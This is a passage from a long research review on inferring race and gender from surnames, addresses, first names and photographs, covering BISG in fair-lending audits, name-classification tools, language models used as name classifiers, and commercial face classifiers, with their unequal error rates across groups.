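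The published correlations allow a rough estimate of the gap that a regression on the probabilities would have given. On Lendio, the BISG probability had a correlation of 0.65 with the photograph label, and the randomly drawn label had a correlation of 0.48. The weighted gap should therefore be about 55% of the regression gap (0.48² ÷ 0.65²). Dividing the weighted gap of 1.3 points by 0.55 gives a regression gap of 2.4 points, almost exactly the gap by photograph. The match is partly luck, because the approval rates are uncertain, but it suggests that a regression could have corrected most of the understatement without photographs.

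*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared methods on 267,212 PPP loans with self-reported race, giving each borrower the most likely label. It measured how often borrowers from each group got their loan from a fintech, a lender that works mainly online and automates much of the process. BIFSG overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40%, and both BISG and BIFSG reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. BIFSG had the best overall classification scores of the six methods that labeled individuals, but it gave the worst estimates of two of the six gaps.

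The comparison also shows that people with findable photographs are unusual. Of the PPP borrowers in the larger dataset, 24% reported being Black, compared with 6.6% in the photograph sample. This is partly because Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez used only loans made out to a named person, while Greenwald and colleagues also traced the owners of companies. But the photograph search succeeded for only about 5% of the PPP borrowers with a BISG estimate and 8% of the Lendio firms. Owners with a current LinkedIn profile may well differ from the rest in education, type of business and credit, so the 43% understatement should not serve as a correction factor for other lenders.

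### Why a lender might favor the wrong applicants

Suppose a regulator limits the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants but can see only their BISG probabilities. A lender has two equally promising applicants. One is a white man whose surname and mostly Black neighborhood give him an 80% probability of being Black. The other is a Black woman in a white suburb, whose probability is 10%. Approving him counts as 0.8 of a Black approval and approving her as 0.1, so a lender close to the limit gains more by approving him.

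Greenwald and colleagues build a model around this incentive. Without regulation, the lender approves every loan whose value to it exceeds the cost. It values loans to Black applicants less on average, because of prejudice or because of real differences in profit. Regulation based on BISG adds a bonus to each loan's value, which rises with the applicant's estimated probability of being Black. Black and non-Black applicants with the same probability get the same bonus, so the gap between them doesn't change. The overall gap narrows only because a larger share of Black applicants than of non-Black applicants have high probabilities.

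In a simulation using figures from Lendio, an unregulated lender approves 9.0% of non-Black applicants and 4.6% of Black applicants. BISG puts this gap at 3.6 points instead of the true 4.4, even though nobody has tried to manipulate the measure. If a regulator then requires equal approval rates as measured by BISG, the measured gap disappears, but a true gap of 1.1 points remains.

The simulation probably overstates how effective BISG is. In this model, the share of the gap that regulation closes is roughly the square of the correlation between the BISG probability and actual race. The simulated regulation closes three-quarters of the gap, which would take a correlation of about 0.87. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.65 on Lendio, which would close only about 42% of the gap.

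### Whether lenders respond this way

Lenders pay attention to what regulators examine. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending, found that government examinations are the main driver of compliance work. Examiners often start by comparing approval rates, so lenders have some reason to care how those rates look. This supports the model's premise but doesn't show that lenders steer loans toward people with high BISG scores.

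Greenwald and colleagues point out that lenders approved 8.7% of the non-Black applicants whom BISG classified as Black, compared with 6.7% of the Black applicants whom it missed, a difference in the direction the model predicts. But a lender that favored non-Black applicants would produce the same pattern even if it knew nothing about BISG.

A better test is whether, among people of the same race, lenders more often approve those with high BISG probabilities of being Black. Among Black applicants, lenders approved 5.6% of those BISG labeled Black and 6.7% of those it missed. For non-Black applicants, the difference was close to zero. The model predicts that a "Black" label from BISG goes with a higher approval rate. In a regression with both labels, it went with a slightly lower one, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Applicants in poorer neighborhoods may have had weaker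 credit, which could hide an effect of regulation, but the data contain no clear sign of one.

In the PPP data, fintechs were 59 percentage points more likely than small banks to have a larger share of Black borrowers when race was inferred from photographs than when it was inferred by BISG. BISG therefore tended to overstate banks' lending to Black owners. Fintechs may have less reason to care about their BISG results because they face lighter regulation, or they may attract Black customers from richer areas, whom BISG tends to miss. The PPP data cannot separate these explanations because they don't include rejected applications.

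### What switching to actual race might do

Regulators may need BISG less once small-business lenders start recording owners' race. To see who might gain from this change, Greenwald and colleagues simulated a small shift in approvals away from applicants with high BISG probabilities and toward applicants identified as Black from photographs. They could estimate only the direction of the effects because they had no data on how lenders would behave without regulation.

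The share of loans going to Black borrowers rose, mostly because more loans went to Black borrowers whom BISG does not identify as Black. Loans also shifted toward areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and fewer Black residents. The change could therefore reduce inequality between Black and other borrowers while increasing it between rich and poor neighborhoods.

The move toward richer areas is the net result of two opposing effects. Removing the preference for high BISG probabilities moves loans to richer areas, since those probabilities depend heavily on the neighborhood. Adding a preference for applicants who are actually Black moves loans to poorer areas, because Black applicants tend to live in them. The first effect was stronger when the researchers made the two changes equally large.

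But the first effect occurs only if lenders currently prefer high BISG probabilities. The approval rates suggest they don't, in which case only the second effect remains and the switch would move loans toward poorer areas. The predicted increase in lending to Black borrowers doesn't depend on this preference, because the second effect alone produces it.

### A fintech audit without a second source

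*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied 79,251 personal loans that an American fintech platform made in 2019. The platform had inferred race with BISG and gender from first names. It could not assign a race to 15% of the borrowers or a gender to 17%. The researchers had no photographs or self-reports to check the labels against.

The study compared profits instead of approval rates. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns, and a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its level of risk. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men seem to have received better terms, and women worse ones. The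 platform had aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and men because it considered them riskier, so the lower returns were unintentional.

The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same applicant data. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. Adding the inferred race and gender corrected both errors. A lender could not legally use the corrected model, but if one did, approvals would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points.

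Coots and colleagues used weighted estimates and got similar results when they instead gave each borrower the most likely label. This is some evidence that the calculation is sound, but not that the labels are accurate, because both versions use the same probabilities. They also suggest that the true differences may be larger than those measured. For race, this is right if Black borrowers earned the platform less than other borrowers with the same surname and address, but that cannot be checked with these data.

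The test of the corrected model has a similar limitation. The researchers sorted borrowers by the same BISG probabilities they had added to the model, so the test shows that its predictions are accurate for groups defined by inferred race, but not necessarily by actual race. If lenders used the model, a white borrower in a mostly Black neighborhood could pay more because of his address, and a Black borrower in a white suburb might see little change.

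## Scholars' names: whom the name tools get wrong

The lending platform that Coots and colleagues studied inferred its borrowers' gender from their first names. Researchers who audit science do the same with scholars' first names to find out, for example, whether scientists cite women less often than men. Publication databases rarely include home addresses, so these researchers usually have to infer race from names alone too.

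Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared the labels that name tools assigned to 19,924 social scientists with their self-reported gender and race. The most popular gender tool mislabeled 4.6% of them overall, but 43% of the Chinese women.

### From a name to a label

A gender tool uses a reference list of people whose sex or gender is on record to calculate the share of people with each first name who are women. In an example from Lockhart and colleagues, 77% of people named Leslie are women, so the tool gives a new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. Most users then label every Leslie a woman, which mislabels the other 23%.

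The most popular tool, genderize.io, draws on more than a billion name records from online sources, according to *The Legibility Gap* (2026). For each name it returns the more likely gender, a probability and the number of records behind it. Cautious users set a cut-off, such as 90%, and treat any name below it as "unknown". A name can also be unknown because the tool has no record of it. Lockhart and colleagues want tools to report these cases separately, since more data might resolve a rare name but won't resolve one like Leslie, which both men and women have.

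Telling the tool which country a person comes from can help, because Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States. But it also leaves the tool fewer records to draw on. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), a comparison of ten name tools, ran 10,000 Chinese first names through genderize.io. Setting the country to China raised the share of correct labels from 70% to 74% but lowered the share of names the tool labeled from 79% to 50%.

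The simplest race tools look up the surname in the census table. Others, such as ethnicolr, are neural networks trained on voter files in which people had reported their race. They process a name as a sequence of letters, so they can also classify names that weren't in the training data. Unlike BISG, none of these tools uses the person's neighborhood, so a surname table labels every Smith white, even one who lives in a mostly Black area.

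### The survey

Lockhart and colleagues emailed about 140,000 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 14% replied. They ran the authors' published names through four gender tools (genderize.io, M3-Inference and the R packages gender and predictrace) and four race tools (predictrace, two versions of ethnicolr, and wru, a BISG program they used without addresses).

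The survey's scoring favored the tools. It left out anyone a tool could not label, and it counted a race label as correct if it matched any of the races the person had chosen. Leaving out missing labels matters a great deal. The gender package had the lowest error rate in the survey, at 4.4%. But in *Inferring gender from first names*, which counted missing labels as failures, the package was right for at most 86% of people, compared with 97% for genderize.io. The gender package seldom gave the wrong gender in that test, so most of its failures must have been names it could not label.

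The table shows how often genderize.io was wrong in the survey. The figures for men and women are estimates based on the 3.5-to-1 ratio of women's to men's error rates and the size of each group.

| | Wrong gender |
|---|---|
| All scholars | 4.6% |
| Men | about 2% |
| Women | about 6.5% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender scholars | 57% |
| Non-binary scholars | 100% |

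The average error rate is low because men made up 58% of the sample. Chinese scholars made up about 5% of the sample, but the published figures imply that they account for roughly 30% of the errors. Non-binary scholars made up less than 1% of the sample but about a sixth of the errors, since the tool can only output "male" or "female". Of the transgender scholars whom the tool misgendered, 92% were non-binary. The error rate for transgender men was 8%.

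Raising the cut-off to 99% did not remove the large differences between groups. Because the tool mistakes women for men more often than the reverse, a study that relies on it will tend to overcount men. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found the same tendency in genderize.io in a test on 11,999 marathon runners.

### Race errors fall on different people

The most accurate race tool, predictrace, was wrong for 14% of scholars, and the least accurate was wrong for 53%. Predictrace mislabeled fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars. It mislabeled between 55% and 80% of those who identified as Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or "other". These errors barely affect the overall error rate, because the sample included 13,508 white scholars and 536 Black ones. If predictrace had mislabeled every Black scholar, that rate would have risen by only about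 one percentage point.

Chinese scholars were among the easiest to classify by race but among the hardest to classify by gender. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool that works for a group on one of these attributes will work on the other.

Error rates also varied within groups by parents' education. Among Indian scholars, predictrace was wrong more often for those whose parents had not gone to college than for those with a parent who had a PhD. The paper contradicts itself about Black scholars. Its results section reports more errors among those with a PhD parent, and the researchers' summary, *What's in a Name?*, gives an 80% error rate for Black scholars from highly educated families. But the introduction and discussion report the opposite and suggest possible reasons, for example that educated Black parents may choose more distinctively Black names. The results section is probably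 right, since the summary and the reported size of the difference both agree with it.

### Information that the name has lost

More data would not fix most of these errors. The Chinese name 张伟 is masculine and 张薇 is feminine, but English-language journals print both as "Wei Zhang", and no tool can recover the difference from that spelling. Spanish first names still indicate gender in English, and Hispanic scholars had below-average error rates. Black Americans' race is hard to infer from surnames because slavery left Black and white families sharing many of them.

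Researchers often drop the names that the tools handle badly. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) excluded authors with the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) set minimum accuracy levels for its gender labels, which sharply reduced the share of authors from China. These exclusions make the remaining labels more accurate but leave many Asian scientists out of the results.

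### How cut-offs remove Black authors

Cut-offs also distort counts by race. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, tested them on 1.6 million American authors. In the 2010 Census, 94% of people named Rodriguez were Hispanic and 92% of people named Washington were Black, so both names pass a 90% cut-off. But more than a million people were named Rodriguez, and only 177,000 were named Washington. Most Black Americans have less distinctive surnames, like Williams (48% of people with that name are Black), and a 90% cut-off excludes everyone with such a name.

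With that cut-off, every method the researchers tried severely undercounted Black authors, whether it used surnames, first names or both. Most also overcounted white authors. A related study that Pipal and colleagues cite put the undercount of Black people at about 19% and the overcount of white people at 16%. Lower cut-offs don't solve the problem, because they admit more wrong labels. Two reviewers looked up a sample of authors online and found many doubtful "Black" labels among names with a probability between 70% and 80%.

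Kozlowski and colleagues therefore advise against cut-offs and recommend weighted estimates, in which someone named Lee adds 0.44 to the Asian total, 0.37 to the white total, 0.17 to the Black total and 0.02 to the Hispanic total. This keeps everyone whose name is in the table. For people with unlisted names, they suggest using the average of the other authors instead of the national average, because about a quarter of American authors are Asian, compared with 5% of the population. This probably still undercounts Asian authors, since recent immigrants are more likely to have unlisted names.

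They measured the undercount against their own weighted totals instead of authors' self-identified race, which weakens their evidence. Those totals apply national surname shares to a profession in which Black Americans are probably underrepresented. In the census table, 48% of people named Williams are Black, but the share among authors with that name is probably lower. The weighted count of Black authors is therefore probably too high, and the true undercount smaller than it appears. The CFPB's test on mortgage applicants overcounted Black people by 20% for much the same reason.

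### What a name can't state

Even a perfectly calibrated tool might measure the wrong thing. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that a person's identity, upbringing, self-expression and how others perceive them are different things, and that researchers who infer "gender" or "race" from a name often don't specify which they mean.

The meaning of a name depends on the setting. Nicola is a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. In the United States, names without a clear gender are becoming more popular, so old records become less reliable for inferring gender. Germans associate the name Kevin with lower social class, which gender and race tools ignore. People also change their names. Some Chinese professionals adopt Western first names, and colonial governments forced Western names on Indigenous people. In one study, half of the gender-nonconforming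 people who changed their names chose a neutral one.

An error rate measured in one setting therefore doesn't carry over to another. Gautam and colleagues conclude that readers should not take a name-based analysis seriously unless it includes self-reports from the people it describes. This is a demanding standard, but the wide variation in Lockhart's results supports it. (Gautam and colleagues overstate those results in one place, where they give 86% as the highest overall error rate. It was the best race tool's accuracy.)

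Lockhart and colleagues accept much of this criticism but would still allow some uses. They propose five principles:

1. Be willing to refuse. Researchers seldom infer sexuality or disability from names, however useful the data would be, and gender and race often deserve the same restraint.
2. Use names to study how others classify people. A study of whether journals reject authors with East Asian names can infer ethnicity from names, because editors may do so too.
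3. Build the tool for the population under study. In one Indonesian district, the choice between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names is a good guide to how religious a family is, but the same model would fail elsewhere.
4. Label only the groups that the tool recognizes reliably.
5. Publish only aggregate estimates, and check them against a survey of some of the same people.

*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) is close to the second principle. It studies how citations vary with how masculine or feminine an author's first name is, and treats the name and the person as separate things. The fourth principle is a serious problem for auditors, because the groups that tools recognize poorly, such as Black Americans and Chinese women, are often the groups being audited for unfair treatment.

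### When totals are sound

Defenders of name tools usually argue that adding up the probabilities can give the right total even where many individual labels would be wrong. This answers the objection that a person's identity can't be determined from their name, since the total isn't used to classify any one person.

The total is right only if the people under study resemble the reference population. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Suppose 77% of Leslies in the whole association are women, and the name is as common among the women in each section as among women in the whole association, and likewise for men. Bayes' rule then implies that about 93% of the Leslies in the sex and gender section are women, compared with 56% in mathematical sociology. A tool that uses 77% for both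 would understate the difference between the sections. Weighting can't help with non-binary people, because the reference lists contain none.

Name tools can also get a group's total right and a disparity wrong. Pipal and colleagues drew a sample of about 20,000 North Carolina voters, of whom exactly 25% had reported being Black. Adding up the probabilities from pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, gave a Black share of 24.7%. But the same probabilities gave an estimate that Black voters were 21 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats, when the true gap was 53 points.

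BIRDiE, the method of McCartan and colleagues, came within 3 points of the true gap using surnames alone, which is encouraging for anyone who has no addresses. However, its estimates can be wrong where people react to the name itself, and researchers studying citations or peer review may want to detect that very reaction.

Individual errors can still distort a regression. If a researcher uses inferred gender to explain citations and also adjusts for race, the high error rate for Chinese women will distort the estimates for both gender and race. Lockhart and colleagues warn that no single correction can fix this, because errors rise with parents' education in some groups and fall in others.

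### Language models as name classifiers

A large language model is trained on many texts that mention people's names alongside their ethnicity, so it can guess race from a name without a table of names or labeled examples. This approach queries the model about each person directly, whereas ℓBISG uses a model only to write lists of typical surnames. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested it on 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

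Given only full names, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified the self-reported race of 83% of voters in Florida and 82% in North Carolina. Adding the county raised both figures by about a percentage point. BISG with first and middle names scored 78% in both states. The next table shows the percentage of each group that each method got wrong when both had the county.

| | Gemini, Florida | BISG with names, Florida | Gemini, North Carolina | BISG with names, North Carolina |
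|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12 | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Black | 18 | 33 | 20 | 35 |
| Hispanic | 8 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Asian | 27 | 40 | 16 | 26 |

Gemini made far fewer errors on Black and Asian voters and more on white ones. Its training data may have included North Carolina's voter file, because the state publishes it online. But Gemini also outperformed ordinary BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, which don't post their files.

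Newer models are not reliably better. Dasanaike tested 35 models on smaller samples from all four states. Without extended reasoning, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat BISG supplemented with first and middle names in every state. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did worse than the much older GPT-4o in all four. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell from 73% to 33% with reasoning set to high, and it labeled 91% of the voters white, although only a quarter were. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the request, from 76% to 81% across six wordings in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), an earlier version of the study.

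### People the model won't label

Pipal and colleagues got much worse results for Black voters. They tested three small or older models on names alone and allowed the answer "Unknown". The table shows the percentage of all voters in each group who received the right label, so a missing label counts as an error.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname table only | 96 | 17 | 79 | 61 |
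| BISG with census tract | 88 | 63 | 78 | 62 |
| pyethnicity | 88 | 64 | 85 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81 | 44 | 85 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79 | 49 | 82 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 17 | 77 | 63 |

The gap between 44% of Black voters here and 80% in Dasanaike's North Carolina test is too large for the missing county to explain. Dasanaike used a newer version of Gemini and did not offer "Unknown" as an answer. The prompt may also have contributed, because Pipal and colleagues' instructions described the voters as "academic authors", and a model might be less likely to label someone Black if told that the person is an academic.

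Of the eight tools that inferred the voters' race, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy on the people it labeled, at 89%. But it labeled only half of the voters, including 82% of Hispanic voters and 25% of Black voters. It gave "Unknown" for 29% of the sample and refused to classify another 21%. Haiku's high score came largely from skipping difficult names, since pyethnicity was right 94% of the time when it labeled only the half of the voters it was most confident about.

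These missing labels can distort a disparity even when the other labels are right. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels gave a difference of 10.3 years. The main reason was that the Black voters it marked "Unknown" were older than average, perhaps because distinctively Black first names are more common among younger people. Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity removed almost all of this error but made the estimate of the party gap worse.

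In three of the four states in Dasanaike's tests, language-model labels nearly halved BISG's tendency to mislabel Black voters in richer and more educated neighborhoods as white, and they gave better estimates of racial gaps in turnout and neighborhood income. But a model usually returns a single label without a usable probability, so Dasanaike trained a simple classifier on the model's answers to get probabilities. Although these were well calibrated, only five of the 18 resulting confidence intervals for racial gaps contained the true value.

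Language models also can't infer gender from a name that no longer indicates it. According to *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025), four models labeled at least 98% of clearly gendered first names correctly. Pipal and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous names in their set of 10,000 Chinese names. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 28% of the set and matched the more common gender for 88% of those names. Haiku labeled 8%. With a reworded request, Haiku labeled all 200 names in a smaller test but got only 55% right.

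## Face classifiers: gender and race read from images

The name Wei Zhang, written in English, doesn't indicate gender, but a photograph of the person usually does, at least to a human viewer. Researchers therefore run face classifiers on pictures of social media users, news photographs and, increasingly, AI-generated images of people. On everyday photographs, a good classifier agrees with human observers about gender roughly 95% of the time. Race is much harder to classify. The same classifier recognized 93% of the faces that observers had labeled White but only 25% of those labeled Latino.

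### How a photograph becomes a label

A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. A neural network converts the pixels in the box into an embedding, a list of numbers like the one Greenwald and colleagues used when they checked BISG against photographs. A final layer turns the embedding into a score for each category, and the software usually reports the highest-scoring category. If the detector misses a face, that person does not appear in the results.

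People label the training pictures by looking at them, and a program adjusts the network until its top score usually matches their labels. The network therefore estimates perceived race and gender. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues point out in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* that the data available for training and testing determine what such software can do.

A widely used example is FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces and a classifier trained on them. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) took most of the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to judge each person's race, gender and age group. Three workers judged each face, and at least two had to agree on a label. If all three disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo asked three more workers, and discarded the picture if those workers could not agree either. They then trained a classifier on the resulting labels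 and checked by hand the pictures where its label differed from the workers' label.

This removed many careless labels, but also some people whom observers find hard to classify. An auditor's files will include such people, so a classifier's accuracy on FairFace's own pictures probably overstates its accuracy in practice.

### Race by group

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the Census Bureau's categories. They divided Asian people into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, added a Middle Eastern group, and treated Latino as a race that viewers can recognize from a face. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few pictures of them.

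They then tested the classifier on 21,000 faces from other sources: tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests. The table shows how often it agreed with the workers who labeled those faces, averaged over the three sources.

| | Race correct | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| Black | 81.5% | 94.7% |
| East Asian | 76.4% | 90.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% | 98.5% |
| Indian | 61.1% | 96.1% |
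| Southeast Asian | 37.6% | 91.3% |
| Latino | 24.7% | 97.1% |

The Latino figure casts doubt on whether Latino is a race people can identify by sight. Some of the errors must come from the benchmark, because no software can consistently match observers' labels if the observers can't agree on who looks Latino.

Name-based and face-based methods make more errors on different groups. In Florida, BISG identified Hispanic voters more reliably than Black voters, while FairFace was far better at classifying Black faces than Latino ones. The comparison is rough because BISG was tested against self-identified race and FairFace against perceived race. Still, an auditor studying Latino customers could probably identify them more reliably from surnames than from photographs.

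The mix of faces in the training data strongly affects accuracy. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a network on an older collection of 13,000 mostly white faces, and it correctly identified the race of only 40% of Black people in the outside test pictures. The same kind of network identified 76% when trained on just 9,000 FairFace pictures.

A newer approach is to ask a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested several small open models on about 2,000 FairFace photographs, divided equally among the dataset's seven race and two gender categories. The best model got the race right 69% of the time and the worst about 23%, compared with 14% for guessing. Larger commercial models may do better.

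All the models often misclassified Latino and Southeast Asian faces, but they made different mistakes. One labeled 63% of Latino faces East Asian. Another, with the same image component and training process but a different language model, tended to label Latino faces Indian or White. If the observers' labels were the only problem, the two models should have made similar mistakes.

Some models also relied on things outside the face. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas included more background in each picture, the worst model's accuracy on race rose by 14 percentage points, and by 24 points for East Asian faces. Backgrounds can reveal where people live and how much money they have, so a label that depends on them could distort the disparity an auditor measures, much as BISG's use of addresses can.

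### Gender Shades and the retest

The best-known test of face classifiers is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In 2017, it tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labeled faces male or female, using the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The politicians came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments included many women and together covered a wide range of skin tones.

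Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the politicians by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. In August 2018, a follow-up audit retested the same three companies' classifiers on the same portraits and added those of Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of people given the wrong gender.

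| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |

Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as the share of labels that were wrong, or one minus precision. But their totals add up only if the rate is the share of each group's members whom the software mislabeled, which is how most readers have understood it.

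In 2017 the three products correctly identified the gender of 88 to 94% of the politicians overall, but they did much worse on darker-skinned women. Such errors would have distorted an audit. IBM's labels imply that about 215 of the 589 darker-skinned politicians were women, when the actual number was 271, because the software mistook far more women for men than men for women.

The African portraits were often of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were good and whose politicians had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabeled 24% of the darker-skinned women.

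The three companies named in the first audit all released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, did much worse in 2018 than Microsoft and Face++. This suggests that the publicity helped, although nobody had measured how Amazon and Kairos performed earlier. The three named companies may also have improved more on portraits like the audit's than on other pictures. The researchers had not released the portraits, but the paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the collection.

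IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up audit. IBM had counted only the labels in which its software was at least 99% confident. Name tools can also look more accurate when they leave out people who are hard to classify.

Current systems are harder to compare with these results, partly because IBM has left the market. In the tests by Atabuzzaman and Thomas, the accuracy of three conventional vision-language models differed by only 1 to 3 percentage points between women and men. But a model of a newer type correctly labeled 92% of men and only 69% of women when the images showed little more than the face. The difference almost vanished when the images showed more of the surroundings. Large gender gaps are avoidable, but an auditor can't assume that a recent model has none.

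*Gender Shades* used only two gender labels, which three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, assigned from each politician's name, title (such as Mr. or Ms.) and photograph. The companies whose software was tested did not say whether it was supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that two labels could not adequately represent transgender identities, and the study could not show how the software treated transgender people.

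### Photographs of trans and non-binary people

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested this with 2,450 public Instagram photographs. They chose seven hashtags that people use to describe their own gender and collected 350 pictures for each. Every picture had to show one clear, mostly unobstructed face without heavy filters, so the conditions favored the software. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each company's product labeled correctly, using the hashtag as the correct label.

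| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros occur because each product could return only two opposite labels. Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine", which it described as gender appearance, while the others used "male" and "female".

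The figures for trans people may not apply to trans people in general. Those who use #transman may be more likely than other trans men to be early in their transition, or to post pictures about it. Some people who use #man are also trans. But the four products can still be compared, because they were all tested on the same pictures. Amazon mislabeled 38% of the trans men and Clarifai 24%, but Clarifai did worst on trans women.

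Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few trans people and a narrower range of men than of women, but the companies did not publish the data. More varied data might help the software recognize trans men and women, but it can't help non-binary people if the software has no label for them.

The test also shows an ethical difficulty with such audits, since the researchers had to send photographs to the companies without asking the people pictured. To limit the harm, they used only services that would not keep the pictures or train on them. This ruled out Face++, which reserved the right to use customers' photographs in its own research. The researchers also deleted their own copies afterward.

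### Whether a face can show gender

Researchers had earlier raised a more basic objection to automatic gender recognition. In 2018, Keyes reviewed the academic research on the technology and warned that sorting everyone into two groups could reinforce the exclusion of trans people. That year, Hamidi and colleagues asked transgender people about the technology and found widespread concern.

The argument is that gender is part of how people understand themselves, which a photograph cannot record. It shows only hair, clothes, makeup and the shape of a face. Software can learn how observers usually interpret these, but a person may look feminine to strangers and not be a woman. Scheuerman and colleagues describe the assumption behind the products as "presentation equals gender". If that assumption is wrong, better training data will only make the software better at predicting what gender strangers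 would think a person is.

The critics also worry about how mislabeling affects people. Several people in the Instagram study wrote about the distress of being misgendered, and software could repeat that experience many times a day. A correct label might please some trans men and women, as some of Hamidi's participants also suggested, but the software makes the most errors on the people who would value a correct label most.

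An auditor can accept all this and still argue that an audit may need only perceived gender. One trans woman in the Instagram study complained that someone in a shop had called her "sir". Three of the four products labeled her male, which was wrong about her gender but matched how the person in the shop had addressed her. That label would be correct in an audit of whether shops treat people differently when they take them for men.

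As with race, the argument that audits need only perceived gender holds only for decisions by people who see a face, and even then it doesn't show that the software measures perception well. In *Gender Shades*, the reference labels came from human observers, yet two of the three products disagreed with those labels for about a third of the darker-skinned women. Products have also disagreed with each other about the same person. Amazon's labeled a shirtless trans man with surgical scars female, while three others labeled him male, so they can't all have matched what a given observer would see.

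The Instagram study didn't have human viewers label the pictures, so it can't show how often software and strangers agree about trans people's gender. An auditor who relies on perceived gender should therefore have several people label a sample of the photographs and compare their answers with the software's. The sample should include pictures the viewers disagree about. FairFace's method discards such pictures if the disagreement persists, and a classifier that must choose between two labels can't show that viewers are unsure.

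Auditors can answer only some questions with labels of perceived gender, even accurate ones. Suppose that 1% of the men on a platform are trans and that software mislabels 30% of them. The software would then put 0.3% of all the men in the wrong group, which would hardly affect the measured gap between men and women. But the audit could not show whether the platform treated trans men worse than other men.

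### What companies withdrew and what they still sell

In 2019, eight of the ten commercial services that Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed offered gender labels for faces. Google and Imagga did not, but Google's separate image-labeling service still used gendered words, and labeled one trans man with long hair and red lipstick "lady". In February 2020, Google replaced "man" and "woman" in that service with "person".

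IBM stopped selling face analysis altogether in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States. In June 2022, Microsoft announced it would remove the gender label from its face service, along with labels for age, emotion and several other attributes. Amazon kept its male and female labels but warns customers that they describe a face's appearance, not a person's gender identity.

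In 2019, Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft offered no race or ethnicity labels, while Face++, Clarifai, Kairos and the German service Betaface did. Kärkkäinen and Joo attribute the four large American companies' caution to incidents such as Google's photo service labeling Black people as gorillas.

The technology remains available despite these withdrawals. Researchers testing image generators in 2025 could still buy gender labels from Face++, and anyone can download and run FairFace. The law now limits some uses. European law, for example, bans certain kinds of biometric categorization.

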